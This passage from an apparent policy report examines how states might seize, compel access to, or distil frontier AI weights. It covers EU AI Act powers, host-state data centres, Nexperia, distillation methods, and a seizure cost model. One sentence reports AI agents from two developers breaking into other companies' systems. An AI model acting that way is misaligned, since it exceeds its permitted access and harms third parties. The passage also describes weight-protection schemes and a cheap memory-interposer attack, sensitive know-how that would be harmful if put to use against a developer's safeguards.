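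However, a government that took over a developer could lose the engineers it needed to build the next model, and it would have to pay for a company that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A more serious objection is that a takeover would remove the developer's ability to refuse government demands. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic could refuse to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance because it was a separate company with its own lawyers and access to independent courts. A state laboratory under the defence secretary could not have done so. But the Pentagon obtained the terms it wanted from Anthropic's competitors, so private refusals are a weak safeguard when several companies can supply a similar model.

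A minority stake is a milder option. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised the company in grants. A similar stake in an AI developer would give the public a share of the profits, but no right to the weights and little say over how the company used them. The government would also profit from a company it was supposed to regulate, which could make it slower to block a dangerous model.

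### How far each measure went

| Measure | What the government did | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on exporting weights, January 2025 | Published it | Companies never had to comply | The next administration withdrew it |
| Defense Production Act, February 2026 | Threatened to use it | Anthropic refused | The administration apparently dropped the threat |
| Ban on federal use of Claude, February 2026 | Ordered it | Agencies complied within days | Lin suspended it in March and ruled against it in August |
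| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, February 2026 | Ordered it | Some contractors began to look for other suppliers | Lin suspended it in March and ruled against it in August |
| Designation under section 3252, March 2026 | Ordered it | The Pentagon began to remove Claude | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under the 2018 law, March 2026 | Ordered it | The Pentagon began to remove Claude | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
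| Licences for foreign access, June 2026 | Ordered it | Both models went offline worldwide | Access returned from 30 June |
| Chinese export controls, October 2026 | Published a draft | None required yet | Not final |
| Nationalisation and power to block models | Legislators proposed bills | None required | Not law |

The government's orders took effect before any court reviewed them. Agencies removed Claude within days, while Anthropic waited a month for an injunction and six months for a judgment. A developer can therefore win in court and still lose customers it may not get back.

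No government is known to have taken ownership of a developer's weights or forced a developer to hand them over. The American government restricted who could buy or use the models, and China proposed to restrict what its companies could send abroad. The lack of seizures is limited evidence that governments respect private control, because the Pentagon already had Claude on its own systems and could buy similar models from Anthropic's competitors, so it had little to gain from seizing the weights. A government without that access or those alternatives would have a stronger reason to seize them.

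## Can foreign states get a model whose owner will not share it?

European governments had much less access to Anthropic's models in early 2026 than the Pentagon did. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, which can find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and, in principle, exploit them. The company gave a preview to a small group of mostly American companies and agencies, with no European Union government among them, so that the group could repair its software before attackers had similar tools.

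A foreign state's options depend mainly on where the weights are. If they are outside its territory, it can ask for access or make access a condition of selling in its market. If they are in a data centre on its territory, it can send police to seize them. It can also let its companies train a model that imitates the original, without taking the weights.

### Europe's requests for Mythos

Central bankers were among the first to complain. The Bundesbank's president, Joachim Nagel, argued that all relevant institutions should have Mythos, to avoid distorting competition, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). His colleague Michael Theurer told Reuters journalist Becker that European governments should approach "the company — or rather the United States". The real obstacle was the US government. Anthropic wanted to extend access to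 about 70 more organisations, but the White House opposed this while itself using Mythos through the National Security Agency, as The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* reports.

By 11 May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. OpenAI, meanwhile, offered the Commission its own cybersecurity model. In *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026), the Cambridge researcher Harry Law suggests that Anthropic was also cautious because Britain's AI Security Institute had a record of testing models and the EU's AI Office did not. European banks had no legal claim to the model either. According to ActuIA's *AI & Banks*, EU rules require banks to manage digital risks but do not entitle them to the tools.

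In early June the EU agreed with Anthropic that its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would get access to Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Days later the US export directive took the model offline. ENISA began testing it in September. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that the two sides spent the months in between negotiating how far ENISA could use the model, and that ENISA still could not use the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

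The EU therefore waited five months for one agency to test a model that was no longer the newest. The EU is one of the world's largest markets and a close partner of the United States, so a smaller country could expect to wait longer. The delay also shows that persuading the developer is not enough if the developer's home state objects.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

During the talks, the Commission hinted that it might soon be able to require access to Mythos. Its spokesman said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," that access, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

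Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. It may evaluate compliance only if the information it has already collected is insufficient. The Commission can request access to the model for either purpose, and must give its reasons and a deadline.

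Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lets the European Commission request access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission may also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while using it, and can request every level of access that the provider's own employees have. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

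On paper, this is among the strongest powers that any government has over a foreign developer's weights in peacetime. But it is a power to examine a model, and several rules stop the Commission from turning it into a power to use or keep one:

- The access must suit the objectives of the evaluation. Searching European banks' software for flaws would serve neither of the purposes in Article 92, although that was the main reason Europeans wanted Mythos.
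- The Commission and its experts must protect trade secrets, source code included, under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*.
- Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it once they no longer need it, according to the wording in myctrl.tools' *Article 78.2*.

A 2025 post on the Oxford Law Blogs argues that these protections favour companies, which can obstruct regulators merely by claiming that something is confidential. The July regulation partly addresses this by barring providers from imposing technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and by allowing the Commission to make them switch off logs that record what its evaluators do.

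Evaluators have a good reason to keep the owner from logging the tests, because the owner could use the logs to prepare its next model to pass them. But the logs would also help the owner notice if someone copied the weights. Without them, the owner would have to rely on the Commission's security and its promise of confidentiality. Running the evaluation on the owner's own servers would reduce this risk, and the regulation permits this because it provides for access to the model and does not require the owner to hand over a file.

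A developer could also avoid the Act by keeping a model out of the EU, because the Act's rules for these models apply when a provider places one on the EU market. Whether a preview for a few selected partners counts is debatable. If the Commission finds an apparent infringement that risks serious harm, it can urgently bar a model from the market, but a ban would not give Europe access to it. The developer's home state could also forbid the developer to comply. Dresser France faced such a conflict in 1982, when France ordered it to ship compressors and the United States ordered it not to.

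The Commission has so far used its milder powers, and no public record shows that it has demanded anyone's weights. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, while lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. By late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups urge EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the Act, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

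### Options for states that depend on foreign models

A state that cannot force a foreign developer to share a model can try to depend less on that model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, August 2026), by two academics at the University of Surrey, examines what is realistic for countries without a leading developer of their own.

Training a competitive model appears to be out of reach for almost all foreign states. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for the most advanced AI. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown by about 3.5 times a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, whereas Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts. Better methods halve the computing power needed for any given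 level of capability roughly every eight months. A determined state can therefore match the previous year's leading models, but its adversaries may have newer, more capable ones.

Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend things that a small state can buy:

| Option | Rough cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic data centres that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government or company cuts off access |
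| Legal control over data, and the power to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreigners can see sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | The market ignores local needs |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The state cannot judge or operate what it buys |

They also advise governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. The state should store that model's weights itself and regularly practise switching to it, because a foreign government can shut down a download site as easily as it can cut off a subscription. Before the next cut-off, governments should negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.

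The open-weight reserve is the most useful part of this advice, and recent tests suggest how much capability it would provide. British and American government testers compared Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 with leading closed models in July 2026. On a simulated company network where a full break-in took 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the break-in once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 exploited none of them to run arbitrary code, while the most capable closed models did so with 20 on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference.

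So K3 would be a serious fallback for routine defensive work but a poor substitute for Mythos. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more specialised chips. A country would therefore gain little from downloading the weights unless it also bought the hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that a state following their advice would still depend on diplomacy for the best models. Using suppliers from two producer countries would in practice mean one American and one Chinese supplier, an arrangement many defence ministries would not accept.

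### When the weights are in the host's data centre

Developers increasingly want to run their models near foreign customers, and some foreign governments are paying to build the data centres. The largest example is a campus in Abu Dhabi that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States have agreed on, which could draw five gigawatts. Its first major project, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company HUMAIN plans 2.2 gigawatts of data centres.

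A developer that serves a model from Abu Dhabi has to keep a copy of its weights there. The host state controls the land, the power supply, the network connections and the entry permits of foreign engineers. Its police can enter the building and its courts can give orders to local staff. A government that wanted the weights could make their delivery a condition of the operating licence, obtain a search warrant in a criminal investigation, requisition the equipment under emergency powers, or expropriate the local company that owns it. These legal steps would not be difficult for a state that controls its own courts.

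Getting a usable file is harder. A careful developer encrypts the weights on disk and holds the keys abroad. The machines need the decrypted weights to run the model, but they can keep them in working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Officials who carried away the servers might therefore have only an encrypted file. The developer could also program the system to stop unless it received authorisation from headquarters every few hours. Cutting the network cable would then shut the model down, whereas a system that waited for a shutdown command would keep running.

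These defences work best against a sudden raid. A host that prepared in secret could recruit an engineer or place equipment inside the building months in advance. Specialised chips can keep data encrypted while they use it, but in October 2025 academic researchers defeated several such systems with a device placed between the processor and its memory. The device cost less than $1,000 to build, and the attack required physical access to the machine, which a host state has.

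Even a successful seizure would give the host only one version of the model, without updates, and the home state could stop shipping chips and spare parts. That threat matters a great deal in the Gulf. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the UAE as accepting American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in exchange for proximity to the leading developers. The UAE has reportedly deployed about $148 billion in AI investment since early 2024, and much of that would lose value without American chips. I think a seizure there is unlikely while relations are good. It becomes more likely after a change of government or alliance, or in a war, when the host may no longer expect more shipments.

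### Nexperia

In 2025 the Netherlands showed how quickly a peaceful state with strong courts can take control of technology from a foreign owner. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that the government had never used in this way, and gained the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. He said he feared that Nexperia's management was moving technology and production out of Europe. Within days, at the request of other Nexperia managers, an Amsterdam court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator's control.

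Wingtech still owned the shares but had lost control of the company. The Dutch government had not needed to expropriate or pay for anything. A host state could do the same to a local company that holds model weights, replacing managers who refuse to hand over the keys. This would work less well if nobody in the country had the keys. Nexperia was a Dutch company with its headquarters, patents and many of its engineers in Europe, whereas an American developer's foreign data centre may employ only technicians.

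China retaliated on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company made most of its wafers, the discs from which chips are cut, in Europe, but it sent about 70 percent of these to China for packaging and testing. Carmakers soon began to run short of chips, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. The Chinese factory had announced that it would no longer take instructions from the Dutch headquarters, which then stopped sending it wafers. After talks between Washington and Beijing, China began to allow some exports, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order.

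The court case continued separately, and in February 2026 the Amsterdam court kept Zhang suspended and ordered a formal investigation into how Nexperia had been run. The minister had given up his emergency power after seven weeks, but Wingtech had not regained control.

China had leverage because Nexperia could not quickly move the work done at the factory in China. An AI developer's home state would have similar leverage over a host state that still needed its chips and future models. However, China's retaliation restricted the supply of chips to everyone, including companies with no part in the dispute, and it did not undo the court's measures. Similarly, if a host state seized an American developer's weights, US retaliation might harm the host severely but would not necessarily restore the developer's exclusive control.

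### Suing the host for compensation

Under many investment treaties, a developer could bring its own expropriation claim against the host state, which it cannot do under WTO law. Arbitrators would decide the claim, and most countries have agreed to enforce arbitrators' awards in their own courts.

The developer would need an investment treaty that covers it. The United States has no bilateral investment treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so an American developer would have to invest through a subsidiary in a country that has one, before the dispute was foreseeable. It would also have to show that the weights were part of an investment in the host's territory. A company with a local subsidiary and leased servers could probably show this, but one that only sold subscriptions from abroad would struggle to. Developers can also avoid some of these problems by adding an arbitration clause to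 their contracts with a state-backed partner.

Security is likely to be the host's main defence. In 2011 India cancelled a contract that let the company Devas use satellite capacity and radio spectrum, partly because it wanted the spectrum for its armed forces. Devas's foreign investors brought a claim under India's treaty with Mauritius. In 2016 a tribunal decided that India's essential security interests covered about 60 percent of the spectrum, so India owed nothing for that part under the treaty. It also decided that India had expropriated the investors' interest in the rest. A later award set compensation at about $111 million plus interest, and the investors then had to pursue India's assets through foreign courts.

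A tribunal could in principle divide a claim over weights in the same way, by excusing military use and requiring payment for commercial use. But the case took nine years to produce a figure, and a developer could realistically expect only money, because a tribunal cannot undo the copying of the weights. Treaty claims are therefore useful mainly for deterring host states that care about their reputation with other investors.

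### Copying a model through its answers

To distil a model (the teacher), a company sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and give every possible next token a probability. If the student's developer can see all the teacher's probabilities, it can train the student to reduce this quantity:

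loss = − Σ p(token) × log q(token)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. A closed model's customers normally see only the token that the teacher chose, so the loss becomes −log q(chosen token). The student then learns less from each answer and needs more answers. Worked solutions are especially valuable because they include the steps as well as the result.

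DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model shows how well training on another model's answers can work when the developer consents. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 percent on a difficult mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8 percent, and took a small fraction of the effort R1 did. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it scored 47 percent.

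American developers say that Chinese companies distil their models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending Claude more than 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models.

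Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, Reuters reported in November. American developers do routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the dispute is about distilling another company's model without its consent. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false names to do this evidently expects the supplier to refuse permission.

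An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more plausible to me. DeepSeek's result shows that training on good answers can greatly improve a student model, but its student was already capable, and Alibaba had spent heavily to train it. Chinese developers have also published original work on making training cheaper, and many have rented advanced chips abroad. Distillation probably explains more about how fast they caught up on tasks where American models answer freely, such as mathematics and programming, than about their ability to train large models at all.

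### Why the law gives the owner little help

The developer has no strong intellectual property claim against a distiller. The distilled model's weights are new numbers, so even a court that recognised copyright in weights would not find that the developer's weights had been copied. The original model's answers may have no human author, and developers' terms often assign whatever rights exist in them to the customer. A patent on a training method would help only if the distiller used that method and the developer could prove it.

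Trade secret law is more promising for the developer, but it generally permits a buyer to study a product and work out how it was made. The developer could argue that fake accounts are a dishonest way to get access, citing *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a US appeals court held that collecting millions of insurance quotes with a bot could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. The developer would still have to identify the secret that the distiller took, which would be hard because it willingly sold each answer and the distiller never sees the weights.

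The developer's most direct claim is for breach of terms of use that forbid customers to train competing models. But it has to find out who opened the account, and then enforce a judgment against a company whose staff and assets are in China. A Chinese court might be sympathetic in some cases, as the Beijing court was to Douyin, but the rival's model in that case had internal data largely identical to Douyin's, while a distilled model's internal data would not closely match the original's.

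The weakness of these rights also makes it harder to accuse the Chinese government of breaking international rules. Saudi Arabia breached TRIPS by failing to prosecute an obvious pirate, but China could answer that TRIPS doesn't require states to prosecute distillation. The American government could rely on Article 39, whose footnote treats breach of contract as a dishonest commercial practice, but it would again struggle to show what the secret was. Developers have more to gain from blocking suspicious accounts, hiding the model's detailed reasoning and limiting who can use their strongest models. None of these measures prevents distillation completely, and each makes the product somewhat worse for honest customers.

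### What each route gives the state

| | Supervised access | A fixed copy | An approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the state gets it | Negotiation, or an evaluation under laws such as the AI Act | Seizing weights stored on its territory, with the keys | Its companies distil the model |
| What it can do | Test the model, and use it within agreed limits | Run and modify the model without the owner's permission | Run, modify and publish its own model |
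| What it lacks | Control, because the owner or its home state can end access | Updates, support and perhaps new chips | Some of the original's ability, especially on tasks the owner restricts |
| What the owner loses | Some secrecy | Exclusive control of that version | Part of its lead, and some customers |

Supervised access is enough for a regulator checking whether a model is dangerous, but it is a poor basis for national defence, because ENISA's access can end as abruptly as everyone else's did in June. A government preparing for war would value a fixed copy much more. A single model that finds software flaws could be worth stealing even if it became obsolete within a year, because it would find real flaws in that time.

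For a state that mainly wants economic benefits, distillation is the most attractive of the three. It requires no raid and breaks no clear rule of international law, and the state only has to let its companies do it. The companies also keep the engineers who trained the student model, so unlike a state with seized weights, they can build the next version.

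## How far do precedents from patents and machines apply to model weights?

Most precedents for states overriding private control involve patents or machines. A compulsory licence permits its holder to make something, while a government that seizes a machine can start using it. Weights are more like the machine, because a state can run a model without knowing how the developer trained it. But a state can copy weights at almost no cost, which it cannot do with a machine.

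### Drugs, machines and weights

| | Patented drug | Machine | Weights of a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the state find it? | Yes, the patent is public | Usually, because it is bulky and stays in one place | It can find the data centre, but perhaps not a readable file |
| Does taking it transfer the capability? | No, a licence only gives permission | Partly: the state gets what this machine produces, but may be unable to build another | Yes, for that version of the model |
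| What else does the state need? | A factory, ingredients, approval from regulators and sometimes know-how | Operators, materials and spare parts | Chips, electricity, software and engineers |
| How fast does it age? | Slowly | Over years or decades | Possibly within months |
| Can the state undo the taking? | Largely, by ending the licence | In principle, by returning the machine | No, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone |

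Governments have rarely had trouble finding the technology they wanted. The American custodian of enemy property could look up German patents in a public register, and the Dutch minister knew where Nexperia was based. Weights are easier to hide. At one byte each, the 2.8 trillion weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would fit on an ordinary hard drive. If a developer has encrypted a copy, it can also make that copy useless from another continent by destroying the key.

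Weights differ most from the precedents in how much capability a state gets by taking them. American firms needed nearly a decade to make BASF's ammonia process work, and Soviet engineers needed about two years to copy a jet engine they could take apart. A state that had the weights, the keys and suitable computers could probably run the model within days.

A state that took a model's weights would still need computers to run the model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a preprint by Grogan (2026), argues that running models, not training them, is becoming the main continuing cost of AI. A drug manufacturer can often buy ingredients from several countries, but very few companies design chips that can run the largest models, and the United States restricts who may buy those chips.

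Weights do not wear out, but they lose value as competitors release better models, defenders repair the software flaws that a model can find, and the model's training data becomes outdated. How quickly this happens depends on the use. A model that translates intercepted messages may stay useful for years, while one that attacks computer networks may soon face defenders with better tools.

Ageing also matters because nothing else reliably reverses the taking of weights. A government can end a compulsory drug licence or return a machine, although the government's engineers will remember what they learned from the machine. If it returned a weights file, the developer could not know whether another copy remained. The developer would recover its advantage only by releasing a better model.

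### Moderna's patents and the South African hub

A patent licence sometimes transfers very little, as the Covid-19 vaccines showed. On 8 October 2020 Moderna (2020) promised not to enforce its Covid-19 patents against other makers of vaccines for the disease "while the pandemic continues". This gave manufacturers everywhere roughly the same rights as a compulsory licence, without a royalty.

The pledge did not mention know-how. Doctors Without Borders (2020) objected on the same day, saying that giving up patents alone was not enough. Unlike a simple drug, a vaccine is hard to copy by analysing the finished product. *Accelerating COVID-19 Vaccine Production via Involuntary Technology Transfer* (Gurgula, 2021) gives this as a reason to license trade secrets as well as patents.

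In June 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Medicines Patent Pool started a programme to help poorer countries make mRNA vaccines. They chose Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, as the hub. Afrigen's original budget assumed that an established manufacturer would teach it the process. For *Our project, your problem?*, Herder, Benavides and Habibi (2024) interviewed 35 people in and around the programme and found that Pfizer, BioNTech, Moderna and CureVac had all been unwilling to share their technology. "They didn't even want to talk," Afrigen's chief executive told them.

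Afrigen chose to copy Moderna's vaccine because of the pledge, and worked from public information with help from public scientists. Wits University's *mRNA vaccine technology is key to Africa's public health independence* (2026) describes how one of the university's research units adapted its own mRNA methods for vaccines and shared them with Afrigen. Within about six months Afrigen had a candidate vaccine, and Meyer (2022), in *Moderna wouldn't share its vaccine technology*, reported in early February that it had made its first tiny batches. Sceptics had expected trouble enclosing the mRNA in fat globules. Afrigen bought a machine for this step from a Canadian firm, and its scientific director later questioned why there had been so much "hype" about it.

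Getting from a laboratory batch to an approved vaccine was much harder. *Without shared tech, South Africa's mRNA COVID-19 jab faces 2-year lag* (Jerving, 2022) quotes a WHO official's estimate that approval could take up to three years without a manufacturer's help, or 12 to 18 months with it. Without a partner, Afrigen would have to run new clinical trials. Even the three-year estimate was too short. The Medicines Patent Pool (2025) announced in April 2025 that the vaccine had passed a safety study in animals. South Africa's regulator did not certify Afrigen to make products for early human trials until May 2026, according to *Failure was Never an Option* (Cullinan, 2026).

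The lack of know-how explains only part of the delay. Demand for Covid-19 vaccines had fallen by then, so there was less reason to finish this one. African manufacturers also struggle to find steady buyers. Imray (2026) reports in *South Africa's Biovac aims to dramatically increase vaccine production* that Africa makes about 1 percent of the vaccine doses it needs and produces only one vaccine, for yellow fever, from start to finish.

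Patents were also a problem. The Petrie-Flom Center's *No take backs* (2022) argues that Moderna's pledge was legally binding, but only during the pandemic. In March 2022 Moderna (2022) made the pledge permanent for vaccines used in 92 poorer countries and said it expected manufacturers elsewhere to respect its patents. Afrigen could therefore supply those countries, but it risked a patent claim if it sold the vaccine at home in South Africa, which is not among the 92. Devex's *Moderna's patents stand in way of mRNA vaccine hub's grand vision* describes this as an obstacle to the whole programme.

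The closest equivalent in AI would be for a government to suspend patents on training methods. A skilled laboratory might benefit slightly, but most countries would gain nothing they could use. Seizing weights is more like seizing finished vaccine that the state can then copy for free. A state that wanted to train a successor to a seized model would be in a position like Afrigen's, with the product to study but nobody from the company to explain how to make it. It might make quick progress in the laboratory, as Afrigen did, and then take years to match the developer at full scale.

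### The obsolescing bargain

The best-known explanation of when governments seize foreign investments is the "obsolescing bargain", which the economist Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out how it works. Before a mining company invests, it can go elsewhere, and it has money and skills that the host country lacks, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has built the mine, it cannot take the mine away. Local people learn to run it, and the government needs the company less each year. The government can then raise taxes, demand a share of the business or take all of it.

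Later studies support Vernon's argument much better for mines and oil fields than for other industries. Hajzler (2011), in *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, reports that since 1960 about 40 percent of expropriations in developing countries had been in primary industries, mostly mining and oil, although these industries produced only about 22 percent of output. A government forcing out one or more foreign firms in one industry in one year counts as one expropriation. Duncan (2006), in *Price or politics?*, found that governments were more likely to seize mineral investments when mineral prices were booming, so the value of the investment seems to matter as well.

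Manufacturers kept more of their bargaining power. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found no general tendency for them to lose bargaining power. Where technology kept changing and the factory belonged to an international network, the company's power declined very slowly and could even grow. Kobrin measured how much of each subsidiary the parent company owned, so the study is better evidence about pressure to share ownership than about seizure. Eden and colleagues describe similar results from India, where companies with more advanced technology held their position better between 1973 and 1985.

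A company's political connections also affected how much it recovered. Chile nationalised the copper mines of the American companies Kennecott and Anaconda in 1971. Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside Chile, recovered nearly the full value of its investment, while Anaconda, which had not, received nothing.

A host country can use a copy of a model in a local data centre without the owner, just as it can use a mine. However, a mine can produce for decades, while the copy falls behind once the developer releases a better model. As long as new models are much better than old ones, the developer is in the position of Kobrin's high-technology manufacturers. That position would weaken if progress slowed, if the host trained its own engineers, or if one model became so valuable that the host no longer cared much about the next.

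### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how these considerations fit together. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real model or state.

Suppose a state gets a value *v* of 100 a year from using the latest model and pays a price *p* of 20 a year for a licence. It discounts future benefits at a rate *r* of 0.05 a year. If it seizes a copy, it stops paying but gets no updates, so the copy loses value at a yearly rate *d*. If it keeps its licence, it always has the latest model, but it runs a yearly risk *q* that someone cuts off its access for good. The totals over all future years are:

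value of a seized copy = v / (r + d) − cost of retaliation

value of licensed access = (v − p) / (r + q)

Ageing and the risk of a cut-off have the same effect in these formulas because both make later years count for less. The copy loses half its value about every eight months when *d* is 1, and about every seven years when *d* is 0.1.

| Situation | d | q | Seized copy, before retaliation | Licensed access |
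|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ages fast, access is secure | 1 | 0.05 | 95 | 800 |
| Model ages slowly, access is secure | 0.1 | 0.05 | 667 | 800 |
| Model ages slowly, access is less secure | 0.1 | 0.10 | 667 | 533 |
| Model ages fast, access will probably end soon | 1 | 1 | 95 | 76 |

With a fast-ageing model, seizure makes sense only if *q* is above 0.79, which corresponds to losing access after about 15 months on average. With a slow-ageing model, the threshold is 0.07, or about 14 years, before accounting for retaliation. In the third row the state gains 133 by seizing, so losses from retaliation worth more than 16 months of the model's value would deter it.

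There is little direct evidence about the real value of *d*. The computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, which happens to match a *d* of 1, but this measures how easily others can catch up with a model rather than how useful the model remains to a state that has it. The EU's cybersecurity agency still wanted to test Mythos 5 after a newer version existed.

The formulas also assume that the state has enough computing power. If running the seized copy cost 20 a year, the state would save nothing by not paying for a licence. A host with a large data centre on its territory already has the chips, but it would eventually need replacements, and the developer's home state could refuse to supply them.

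Another assumption is that seizure ends all access to newer models. This is wrong if a rival developer is still willing to sell to the state. It is also wrong if the state copies the weights secretly, because it can then keep its licence, avoid retaliation and hold the copy in reserve. The state's engineers could also keep the copy useful for longer. Grogan points out that further training can improve a model for a fraction of the original cost, and that connecting a model to current sources of information helps make up for its outdated knowledge. Neither would necessarily make the copy as good as the developer's next model.

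The most important assumption is that the state has a licence it would lose by seizing the weights. If the developer refuses to supply the state, the state must choose between seizing a copy and having no access to the model. Even a copy that soon becomes outdated is then worth seizing if the loss from retaliation is less than 95.

### Why a state might leave the weights alone

States seldom override private control in peacetime, as the small number of compulsory licences for medicines shows. A state that seized weights would also invite retaliation and lose access to the next model. Most states would therefore probably respect a developer's control most of the time.

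The rarity of overrides is the weakest reason to doubt that these precedents apply to model weights. Overrides are rare partly because governments have seldom needed them, since threats alone often brought down drug prices and models worth seizing have existed for only a few years.

The record on retaliation is mixed. American pressure held back Colombia for a time, but not Thailand. States that expropriate foreign investors often lose them only temporarily. Companies kept returning to Bolivia, which expropriated Standard Oil in 1937 and Gulf Oil's concessions in 1969, and was taking over foreign oil investments again in 2006. In Hajzler's figures, natural resources made up 35 percent of foreign investment in countries that had recently expropriated investors and 16 percent in those that had not. He attributes the difference to risky governments offering cheap mineral rights to attract companies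 back.

Retaliation over AI would probably hurt more than retaliation over oil. Oil companies compete for access to oil fields, so a government that has offended one can approach another. A state that lost access to American chips would have far fewer alternatives. But the home state could retaliate only if it knew about the seizure, and it might not know if the host copied the weights in secret.

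Dependence on updates is the best reason to expect a state to show restraint. This explanation fits Kobrin's results and the fact that the Pentagon negotiated for months over a model it already had. The restraint lasts only while the state believes the updates will keep coming. The 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave every foreign government a reason to raise its estimate of *q*.

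### Why a state might take them anyway

Governments have repeatedly put security ahead of private rights when they believed it was at stake, as they did with American Marconi and the German chemical companies. If leaders thought a model could decide a war, they would be unlikely to forgo it out of respect for a foreign company's trade secrets. Writing about openly published models, Grogan says that a government holding the weights "commands the capability on its own terms", because no supplier can withdraw it. The same is true of a seized copy, provided the state can run it.

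High stakes alone do not favour seizure, however, because a state that badly needs the best model will also badly need the next one. If the model in the worked example were worth 1,000 a year instead of 100, a fast-ageing copy would be worth about 950 and secure licensed access 9,800. High stakes matter more because they can make retaliation seem worth accepting. They matter most when the state expects a conflict with the developer's home country, since it cannot then rely on its licence at all.

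Weak enforcement is the other main reason to expect states to take weights. WTO rulings and arbitration awards come slowly, and neither can get the weights back, so the law does little to deter a government that expects to face only a lawsuit.

But weak enforcement across borders also protects developers. Gurgula notes that a government that orders a foreign company to share its secrets may need the company's home country to enforce the order, and many countries have no agreement to enforce each other's orders. If a developer keeps no weights, keys or staff in a country, that country's orders may achieve nothing, however strong its domestic law.

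An ally with a dependable licence and a steady supply of American chips has good reason not to copy the weights. A state that expects a war, or one that no developer will supply, has much less reason to hold back. If the developer's home state threatens to cut off an ally during a trade dispute, the ally has more reason to copy any weights on its territory while it still can.

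## What does this mean for plans that rely on keeping weights secure?

Several plans for making advanced AI safer depend on keeping the best models' weights away from people who would misuse them. These plans mostly address theft, but a government with authority over the developer or the data centre can get the weights without stealing them. How much that matters depends on what security is meant to achieve in each plan.

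### Three uses for secure weights

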